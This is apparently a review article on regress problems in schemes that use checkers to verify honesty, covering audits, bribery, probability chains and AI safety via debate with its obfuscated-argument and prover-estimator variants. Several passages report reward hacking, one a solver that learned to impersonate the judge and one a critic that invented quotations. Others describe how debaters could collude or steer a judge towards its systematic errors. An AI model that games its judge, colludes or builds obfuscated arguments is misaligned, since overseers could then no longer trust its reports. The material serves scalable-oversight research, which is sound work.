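# Regress and grounding problems in recursive schemes for verifying honesty

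## Why checking honesty leads to a regress of checkers

Recursive schemes for verifying honesty use a second party to check what the first one says, then check the second party in turn. Tax offices have long worked this way, with inspectors checking taxpayers and auditors checking inspectors. Developers of AI systems now use models to check other models, because models produce far more text and code than people can read. Proposed schemes include debates between AI systems, bets on what a judge will later think, payments for agreeing with one's peers, prediction markets, votes by holders of a digital token, and networks of people who vouch for one another. In all of them, the second party may be no more honest than the first.

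Suppose a coding model writes a program and reports that it is safe to run. The user cannot read code, so a second model reviews the program and also reports that it is safe. The user can rely on this second report only if the second model is honest and competent. A third model could check the second, but the user would then need some way to check the third, which leads to a regress in which every checker needs another checker.

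Using a better reviewer postpones the question of whether the reviewer is good enough. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a reviewer by the distinctions it can draw. If it can't tell two programs apart, it gives both the same verdict, even when one hides a back door. Finding out which differences it misses requires a more discerning reviewer, which has limits of its own. A pass from a reviewer too coarse for the job looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one. In this theory, an extra reviewer helps only if it can tell apart some pair of inputs that none of the existing reviewers can, so a second copy of the same model adds nothing.

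### Honesty and truth

The user wants to know whether the program is safe and whether the model believes it is safe. Honesty means asserting only what one believes, and *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest AI system in nearly those words. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or happen to say something true while lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and separately measures accuracy by comparing the belief with ground truth. Ground truth here means a fact or measurement whose reliability does not depend on the parties under examination. For the program, it might be a log of what the code did on an isolated machine.

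Suppose the program deletes the user's files. The assurance was false, but the model may not have lied. *Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes false statements that faithfully report a mistaken belief from those that misreport what the model believes. Telling them apart requires checking the belief itself. Interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal activity, can sometimes show what the model believes. Where they cannot, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

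Researchers who test a model's honesty have to estimate its beliefs from its behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* checks whether a model holds a belief consistently, but it uses language models to turn answers into propositions that it can compare, so the measurement itself already depends on a checker. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) assumes that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than reporting a false belief it has learned. That assumption seems fair for trivia, but much less so for claims about a program's safety, because competent people are often sincerely wrong about those.

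Most schemes test claims and infer honesty from the results. If a scheme penalizes false claims but not true ones, and the speaker usually knows which are which, then the speaker's best policy is to say what they believe. The inference is about this policy over many claims, not about any single claim, because the scheme also punishes honest mistakes and misses lies that happen to be true.

### Three ways for a chain to end

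A regress is a defect only if something independent of it requires the series to end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two series with the same structure: every natural number has a successor, and every event has an earlier cause. Few people mind the first, but the second looks bad to anyone with reason to think that past time is finite. A series of checkers also has to end, because each checker takes time and money.

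Ancient sceptics argued that anyone who keeps asking how a claim is known must go on forever, return to an earlier reason, or stop somewhere. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace these three options to a Greek philosopher named Agrippa and illustrate them with someone who fears there is a snake under the bed. A neighbour has reported that a snake escaped. The neighbour heard it from the police, the police from the director of the zoo, and the director from the curator of the reptile house. The sceptics rejected all three options. An endless chain never reaches a source, and a circle relies on what is in doubt. A stop is arbitrary, because a good reason for stopping would itself be one more link in the chain.

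Each ending has defenders in modern epistemology, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* sorts them by the shape of chain they accept. Foundationalists, following Aristotle, accept a chain that stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. A checking scheme also stops this way when it ends in a measurement or in a judge, the person or trusted model whose verdict is final. Ending in a judge is more open to the charge of arbitrariness, because the verdict is one more party's word, whereas a measurement that nobody in the chain can influence is at least a different kind of evidence.

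Coherentists accept chains of justification that repeat, though more careful versions of the view say that justification comes from a whole system of coherent beliefs rather than a single loop. Bertrand Russell objected that a false statement can also fit into a consistent story. His example was the statement that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder, when in fact he died in his bed. Two models that endorse each other's code can likewise be consistent without being reliable. Their endorsements are circular because the chain of checks returns to a party whose reliability was in question.

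Infinitists accept chains of reasons that neither stop nor repeat. Their leading advocate, Peter Klein, grants that nobody can complete such a chain, and holds that a believer need only follow it as far as the context demands. This is a sensible description of how people behave, but it does not establish how many checkers an engineer needs. For the strictest guarantees, no finite number is enough. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no finite tower of general AI supervisors yields an unconditional certificate of safety.

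### How often someone has to look

Most practical schemes do not provide certainty. They check against ground truth only some of the time and rely on the threat of a check to deter dishonesty in the rest of the chain. The simplest version is a random audit, which directly checks a randomly chosen fraction of cases against ground truth. Basic algebra shows how large that fraction must be.

Let a liar gain *G* if the lie passes and lose *L* if an audit exposes it. Audits fall on a fraction *p* of claims, and an audit of a false claim exposes it with probability *c*. The lie then comes to light with probability *pc*, and the liar can expect

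(1 − *pc*)*G* − *pcL*.

Set the payoff from honesty at zero. Honesty pays when the expression is negative, which rearranges to

*pc* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 100 and *L* = 900, the right-hand side is 0.1. If audits expose four lies in five (*c* = 0.8), *p* must exceed 12.5%, or one claim in eight. Such a scheme is grounded because its chain of checks ends in ground truth often enough to deter lying throughout the chain, even if it accepts almost seven in eight claims without an audit.

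A heavier penalty allows a lower audit rate. If *L* rises to 9,900, *p* need only exceed 1.25%. But a party can't lose more than it has at stake, which may be very little if it can return under a new name. The calculation also assumes that audits never judge a true claim false. If they misjudge one true claim in ten, honest parties pay penalties too, and the threshold for *p* in the first example rises from 12.5% to about 14%.

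### Buying the auditor's silence

All of this assumed an honest auditor. Once an audit has exposed the lie, the liar gains 100 if the auditor stays silent and loses 900 if the auditor reports it. The liar would therefore pay the auditor up to *G* + *L* = 1,000 to stay silent.

The auditor now faces the same choice as the liar, with the bribe in place of *G*. Suppose a second auditor uncovers the bribe with probability *q*, in which case the first auditor forfeits the money and loses a further *M*. Refusing a bribe of 1,000 is the better choice only if *q* exceeds 1,000/(1,000 + *M*). If *M* is 900, the same as the liar's penalty, the second auditor has to uncover the bribe about 53% of the time, whereas the first auditor had to catch the lie only 10% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 10% again requires a penalty of 9,000. But then an auditor facing exposure would pay up to 10,000 for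 the second auditor's silence, so the same problem recurs one level up with ten times as much money at stake.

Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992) model this recursion in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*. In their model, an auditor who bargains over taking a bribe must allow for the possibility of later having to bargain over paying one. The model is part of a wider economic theory of monitoring the monitor.

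The full 1,000 is a worst case, and a corrupt auditor does not remove all deterrence, because the liar still has to pay the bribe. If the auditor runs no risk and the two split the 1,000 evenly, the liar pays 500 whenever an audit succeeds. Lying then loses money once *pc* exceeds 0.2, so the audit rate has to double, to 25%. High pay for auditors is a popular remedy, since the prospect of losing a good job works like a fine. But Mishra (2004), in *Corruption*, a review of the economic literature, notes that this remedy depends on someone detecting the bribes. Where detection is unlikely, a high salary may only strengthen the official's bargaining position and raise the bribe. Mishra also points to extortion, in which the inspector threatens an honest party with a false report. This leaves people little reason to be honest, because they must pay either way.

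Bribery is one form of collusion, in which parties meant to check one another coordinate on false reports. Collusion does not require a deal, or even communication. Parties paid for matching each other's answers can settle into an uninformative equilibrium, where they all report the same thing regardless of what they know. AI checkers can also fail together because they share the flaws of the models they check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how the share of work that appears verified then holds steady while the true share falls, because the checker misses the same errors that the worker makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reaches a similar view of software that models write, defend and test in a closed loop, but is fairly hopeful that the problem can be repaired. Using different kinds of checkers, especially deterministic ones, can restore much of the lost independence,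 provided that someone measures it instead of assuming it.

### What an endless chain is worth

A long chain of fallible checkers may seem worthless unless something at the far end is certain. The philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis argued for a general form of this view from 1929 onwards. He reasoned that if each link is only probable, an endless chain multiplies infinitely many numbers smaller than one, and the product shrinks to zero. If each link has a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.61 after fifty links and less than 0.01 after five hundred.

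Atkinson and Peijnenburg show where this goes wrong. A claim may be true even when its support is false, and the product leaves that possibility out. Hans Reichenbach raised the point against Lewis, who doubted that it would help, and in 1949 against Bertrand Russell, who had made the same slip and admitted it. Suppose a claim has probability *a* of being true if its support is true, and *b* if its support is false. Then

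P(claim) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × P(support).

The support rests on a further support. If the same two numbers hold at that link, substituting once gives

P(claim) = *b* + *b*(*a* − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)² × P(next support),

and so on down the chain. After *n* links the far end enters only through a term with the factor (*a* − *b*)ⁿ, which dwindles to nothing as long as *a* − *b* is less than one. What remains is a geometric series whose sum is *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*).

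Take *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.04. The endless chain gives 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. The influence of the far end shrinks as 0.95ⁿ, to about 0.60 after 10 links and 0.08 after 50:

| Links | P(claim) if the far end is certainly true | P(claim) if the far end is certainly false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

So Lewis was mistaken, and a long chain can give its first claim a definite probability even if nothing in the chain is certain. Because influence fades along a chain of checkers, a link fifty steps away has little effect on the first claim, which limits the harm from a corrupt party there as much as the benefit of a flawless measurement.

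An exception arises when the links approach perfection along the chain, with *a* approaching one and *b* approaching zero fast enough. Near-perfect checkers pass along whatever they receive, whether true or corrupted, so the far end of the chain still affects the claim's probability. That probability is undetermined until someone supplies a value for the far end.

Three or more claims that support one another in a closed loop, with *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.04 at every link, also have a probability of 0.8 each, however long the loop. That figure comes entirely from *a* and *b*, which the calculation takes as given, so it doesn't justify trusting models that vouch for each other in a ring.

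Atkinson and Peijnenburg hold that link probabilities must come from observation, and that only this separates a real chain from a fictional one with the same structure. In their example of a line of bacteria, a laboratory can count how often a daughter cell shares its mother's trait. They concede that a foundationalist may regard these measurements as foundations under another name, and they do not dispute the label. For checkers, the counting means comparing verdicts with ground truth on a fair sample of cases, which is again a random audit. This is harder than with bacteria because a dishonest checker may behave better when it is observed, and then the measured *a* and *b* describe only its conduct under observation.

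The example of the two models and the program is still unresolved. The answer depends on three questions that apply equally to a debate, a market or a vote: where the chain of checkers stops, what makes that stopping point reliable, and who gains by corrupting it. If the chain stops at the second model, the user has only that model's word. Occasional test runs on a sealed-off machine would make the stopping point reliable if they were frequent enough to satisfy the audit condition and if whoever ran them reported the results faithfully.

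## Debate: settling a large argument by judging one small claim

In AI safety debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose answers people can't check directly. The user who can't read code would no longer have to trust a second reviewer, because one of the two systems would gain by finding a fault in the program. The chain of checks still ends with a judge, but the judge rules on only a small part of the dispute.

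### The game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. The debaters learn through self-play, competing against copies of themselves as the strongest Go programs did. Once the debaters are trained, users can take an answer without running the debate.

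Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters suggesting a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices and the weather in February, but the debate follows a single line of objections until it reaches a leaf, a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly. A debater who abandons that line and proposes Hawaii instead loses.

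The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". People don't have time to judge every debate, so the plan is to train a model on their verdicts and let it judge most debates. The model adds another fallible checker to the chain, but developers can measure how often it agrees with people by showing both the same debates.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose the judge can add two numbers and look up one entry in a list, but doesn't have time to add up all 1,024 entries. Alice states the total. To support any sum, Alice must split its entries into two halves and state the sum of each, and Bob then disputes one of those two sums.

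Suppose the true total is 50,000 and Alice claims 50,007. The judge checks that her figures for the two halves add up to 50,007, so at least one of them must be false. If the true half-sums are 24,600 and 25,400, Alice might give 24,600 and 25,407. Bob disputes the second, and Alice has to split 25,407 into two sums of 256 entries each. Again at least one figure must be false, and Bob disputes it. After ten splits the dispute is down to one entry, and Alice has to claim a false value for it, say that entry 700 is 58. The judge looks it up and finds 51, so Bob wins.

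If Alice gives the true total and splits it honestly, Bob has no false claim to dispute and loses wherever the debate ends. Alice therefore does best to open with the true total. The judge does ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions, and a list of a billion entries would need only about thirty splits.

This depends on Bob knowing which half is false. If Bob chose at random, an error in a single entry would be found, on average, in only one of every 1,024 debates. The entry the judge looks up is good evidence about the total only because a capable opponent steered the debate there.

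### Why short debates can settle enormous computations

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, to describe which questions debate can settle. Their idealised judge works in polynomial time, so its effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If one system supplies a proof for it to check, it can answer those in NP. An opponent's reply to the proof extends the judge's range by another level, and so does each further round. When the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

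A debate can settle a dispute over a long computation by repeatedly halving the part in question. A computer with *s* bits of memory has only 2ˢ possible memory states, and returning to an earlier one would make it loop forever, so any computation that finishes must do so within about 2ˢ steps. Alice states the result and the memory's contents at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half, and after about *s* halvings they disagree over a single step, which the judge can check. With 100 bits of memory, roughly a hundred rounds could settle a computation of 10³⁰ steps.

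In symbols, Alice wins when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …),

where *q* is the question, the *x*'s are statements and *H* is the judge's verdict. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on until the judge rules for Alice. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

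Optimal play is a strong assumption because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and the paper calls the result an analogy. Real debaters may face obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find, and later protocols try to address this problem. The question must also split into claims that can be judged separately. In a simulation that involves chance, Alice could choose random events that each look plausible but together produce a very improbable outcome, leaving Bob no single false step to dispute. Ordinary judgements often combine pieces of evidence that overlap, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says debate has no good way to handle that yet.

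### When the judge is wrong about a leaf

Now suppose the judge always misreads entry 700 as 58 when it is 51, and reads every other entry correctly. This judge is right about 99.9% of the entries, but Alice can still win with a false total. She can claim 50,007, put the extra seven in entry 700 and report every other entry correctly. The only false claim Bob can pursue leads to entry 700, where the judge will side with Alice. Alice can also lose if she gives the true total, because Bob can steer the debate to the same entry and win.

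If the judge instead misread entries at random, once in a thousand look-ups, Alice's lie would succeed about once in a thousand debates. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the debaters can predict the first kind of error and steer the debate to it.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters put to them. A judge who rarely errs on normal questions may err constantly on the debaters' questions. Auditors can observe which leaves the debaters reach, so they could check a random sample of those. They would still need ground truth, and where no answer key exists, the nearest substitute may be a larger team of experts with more time.

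The same work proposes a partial repair: letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of possible questions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice then wins only if some argument survives every set of errors of that size. A true claim about an exact total would not survive, because Bob could defeat it by overruling a single entry. A claim that the total exceeds 40,000 could survive, provided that no entry is larger than 100. The repair therefore protects claims that leave some margin for error. Irving has also pointed out that biased judges can be a problem even without debate's shortcut, since a complete examination of every branch would inherit their bias.

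People do make errors that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Only the debaters had the story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

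The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so 8.6 points is not an estimate for typical rhetoric. This selection is fairly realistic for debate, because training would also favour whatever sways the judge. But people judged whole cases after six turns, and they might do better on a claim as small as one entry in a list.

### Whether honest judging rewards the right moves

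The 2018 paper suggested telling the judge to reward the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The most straightforward way to do this is to rule for whichever side seems more likely to be right. The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that such a judge would give debaters poor feedback early in training and would not keep them truthful later. If the judge of the sum debate follows no special rules and gives an honest opinion, then after ten splits the judge has heard many claims about sums too long to check and has looked up only one of the 1,024 entries, which is almost no evidence about the total.

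A sceptical judge would therefore remain undecided, while a trusting judge would have accepted Alice's total at the start and would dismiss Bob's objections. Either way, Alice gains nothing by splitting the sum, and each split gives Bob something to attack, so she does better to state a total and refuse to elaborate. Under a stricter instruction to count every unanswered claim as true, whoever speaks last has the advantage. If the rule is instead that the first debater to say something demonstrably false loses, the safest course is still to say as little as possible.

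Paul Christiano, one of the proposal's authors, replied that the judge's inference should depend on how much debate remains. When none remains, the judge makes a best guess. When *N* + 1 steps remain and nobody disputes a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of *N* steps. If the debaters disagree about part of an argument, they debate that part, and the verdict on it decides the whole argument. A debater who refuses to justify a claim then loses to one who offers a defensible justification. Christiano accepted that the assumption fails early in training, when debaters still miss lies, and he considered it an open research question how much a judge may infer from an undisputed claim.

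Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended honest judging for yes-or-no questions where each debater's side is fixed in advance. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced the difficulty. But one debater must then always argue for the false answer, so training no longer leads both debaters towards the truth.

Christiano's reply seems sufficient for sums, where arithmetic determines what a false leaf implies about the total. It is less convincing for program safety, because someone has to decide which smaller claims would together establish that a program is safe, and the judge may be no better at checking that decision than at reading the code.

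### Why the debaters should not collude

Bribery worked in the earlier audit example because the auditor's silence left the two parties money to share. Zero-sum rewards remove that surplus. Suppose the winner of a debate receives 1 and the loser 0, or each receives 0.5 if they draw. If Alice and Bob support the same lie and draw, Bob could have gained another 0.5 by exposing it. Alice would have lost the same amount, so no payment from her within the game could make silence worthwhile for both. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but the debaters could then agree on lies that sounded consistent.

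This argument assumes that the debaters care only about winning. If both want a program with a back door approved, Bob may prefer staying silent to winning. The game would also stop being zero-sum if a debater hacked the system so that both sides always won.

Debate also works only if training teaches the models to expose lies. A model that never tries exposing a lie can't learn that doing so is rewarded, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists exploration guarantees among the things debate still needs. The 2018 paper also describes a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to catch lies, then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

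Developers may use one model for both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched. Zero-sum reward can still make the copies compete if training credits each statement only with the reward of the side that made it. However, a model that maximized the combined reward would have no reason to favor either side, because the total is 1 whoever wins. Copies also miss the same flaws, and no reward can make Bob report a flaw that the model cannot detect. One suggestion in the 2018 paper is to show each debater the other's internal activity, which should make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge.

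Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and its critic. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The reward turned two copies of one model into opponents, but the experiment gave them no goal outside the game that they could have advanced by colluding.

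### Experiments with human and model judges

In some of the main experiments, the judge saw fragments of ground truth that the debaters could select but not falsify, though none of the experiments gave the judge the correct answers. In the 2018 test by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed, revealing real pixels one at a time. The judge, an image classifier, identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. When the liar could change the lie during the game, the figure fell to 74.4%.

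Julian Michael and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with people in every role. The debaters had read a long story, and the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. Bowman (2023) reported in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that judges reached about 84% accuracy, some 10 points more than under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. After months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that AI debaters also helped judges who could not see the story. But when a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton let model judges see the whole problem, debate was little better than asking the judge directly. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge.

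*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests the harder case, in which the judge sees the full task and the proposed answer but no answer key. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored the verdicts against program tests or the known puzzle solutions. Compared with hearing only the solver's defence, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. The other two pairs showed no significant change.

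Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the pairs where debate didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts examined when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference to any of the judges, so the benefit came from a single independent critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result gives little reason to think that longer exchanges help a judge that can already see the whole problem.

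In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, judges had only the arguments and their own prior knowledge. The topics were unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Even with debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected by chance with two options. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no experts verify them, so the answer key is open to some doubt.

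Model judges in the same study gave mixed results. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All five proprietary models still finished well above the human judges' 57.6%, probably because their training data already contained many of the facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had also found that, with debate, model judges imitating particular people outscored human judges on claims about COVID-19, by 78.5% to 70.1%. But a judge that already knows the answer can score well even if the debate adds nothing.

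Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of copies of one model showed no significant gain, and seven copies did no better than three. The debaters argued for assigned claims, so the results describe average errors, not the worst errors a trained debater could find.

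Training pushes a solver to find ways to exploit its judge. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept a weaker judge fixed while the solver and critic learned, and used the answer key only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training directly on the answer key raised accuracy to 77.3%.

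This stability required a limit on the length of the critic's objections, which the researchers tested at up to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solver. Giving the solver a rebuttal improved the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, so further rounds can help during training even though they did not help the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested.

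In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic, which learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its feedback was too noisy.

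## Debate when neither side can find the flaw

In the debate over 1,024 numbers, Bob knew which half of the list contained the error. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that human debaters often lack this kind of knowledge. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

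### A flaw that random search won't reach

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. Alice claims it is prime. She splits her claim into two parts, that the number has no factor below some value *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one of these must be false, but Bob could only tell which by learning something about where the secret factors lie. If he could do that every time Alice split the range, he could factor RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have done.

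The smaller factor of RSA-2048 is at most the number's square root, about 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 rounds of halving narrow the range to a single candidate. If Bob guesses at each split, he reaches the factor about once in 2¹⁰²⁴ debates. In practice, the judge always divides RSA-2048 by a number that isn't a factor, and Alice wins. The chain still ends in a fact the judge can check, but that fact is unrelated to where Alice's argument goes wrong.

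The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob insists there is a flaw somewhere, because Alice can make the same complaint about an honest argument. Suppose Bob offers a long proof that the primality test works, and Alice replies that it contains a mistake she can't locate. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, but so is almost every step in Alice's argument. The judge would have to sample so many steps to tell them apart that the debate would save the judge no work.

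Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, since Bob could explain that mistakes in a proof about primality tests are much easier to find than prime factors. In their physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest argument, Alice picks a supporting claim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. She then defends that claim in the same way. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make her answer easy to defend.

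Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and fragile. One had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the two sides' confidence in any leaf differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a leaf to favour the honest side, which is hard for a non-expert.

The PSPACE result for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a written proof that a fast, randomized checker can verify, so debate reaches little further than a single system that provides a proof. They allowed that random search could still be enough for an argument that is short, or for one that only a large number of flaws could overturn.

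### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to give up recursion. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out all her reasoning in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Alice's claim about RSA-2048 fails under this rule because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

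The name "doubly efficient" refers to the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. For example, a lawyer checking a contract drafted by an AI system would read a fixed number of sentences instead of the whole document, even though a misplaced comma can cost millions.

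Human judgements also vary, and another version of the protocol allows for this. At each step, Alice predicts the probability that a person would answer yes, and the two debaters jointly generate a random number to decide which answer the argument uses. If Bob challenges a prediction, the judge samples human answers to check whether it was close enough.

The weakness is the length of the written argument. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow, so its own reasoning could be far shorter than any version a person could check. Suppose its reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each needs 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person, so that the full version has a million steps. A two-level debate would need only 2,000, because Alice would write the short version and then expand the one step that Bob disputed. But then Alice can include steps that neither side knows how to verify,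 and Bob again doesn't know which one to dispute.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 work, explores a way for Bob to expose this bluff. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently denies it, Bob produces the factor. The trick requires test questions that look exactly like the real ones but have answers Bob already knows. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to be impractical to reverse, even one solved example is hard to produce, so the follow-up leaves open which problems the trick could cover.

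### Betting against probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, gives Bob a task he can do without finding the flaw. In the current version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the judge rules on the last subclaim reached.

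Suppose Alice's argument depends on all ten of its steps being true, but exactly one is false and neither side knows which. Bob can give each step a 90% chance of being true while giving the conclusion no chance. These estimates are consistent, since one of the ten steps is certainly false. If Alice bets that the estimate for some step is too low, she gains 10 points in the nine cases out of ten where the step is true and loses 90 points in the other, so she breaks even on average. She also breaks even if she bets that the estimate is too high. To profit on average, she would have to know more than Bob about which step is false.

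Alice also earns a reward for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimate for a claim and his estimates for its parts. The stakes rise each round. If Bob lies about a true claim, he must eventually either contradict himself or face the judge's ruling, and by then the stakes are high enough for an honest Alice to recover anything she lost earlier.

An honest Alice may still struggle to defend a fragile argument. Suppose all ten steps are true, and Bob again gives each step 90% and the conclusion zero. His estimate for the conclusion is off by 100 points, but Alice can only find errors of 10 points in the steps. With more steps, Bob could hide the same lie behind even smaller errors. The protocol therefore requires stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion satisfies

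P(conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*.

An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 10, because a 10% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is false. An argument from many independent studies can have a much smaller *ρ*. Alice needs stability to win with a true claim, but Bob can defeat a false one without it, so when no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims rather than accepting false ones. An early preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error.

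The corrected theorem guarantees that Bob has a good strategy that takes only a certain multiple of Alice's computing effort, but this multiple grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that nobody could run, since every step requires the true answers. This shows that a suitable strategy exists, but training would still have to find it. The strategy also depends on how Alice plays, and the guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so mistakes are still possible on any particular one.

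In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that the protocol didn't solve the examples from the 2020 debates, where the task was to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, and a stability requirement comes close to doing that. For example, it excludes long mathematical proofs, because a single wrong step ruins them.

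Irving agreed and said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. He wanted more debates with human participants and datasets designed to bring out obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested that the result would still teach many people something important, that obfuscation threatens only the acceptance of true claims. Barnes had always seen it that way. The post left open whether most questions have stable arguments. It reported a proof that they exist when a claim has enough independent evidence, but noted that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

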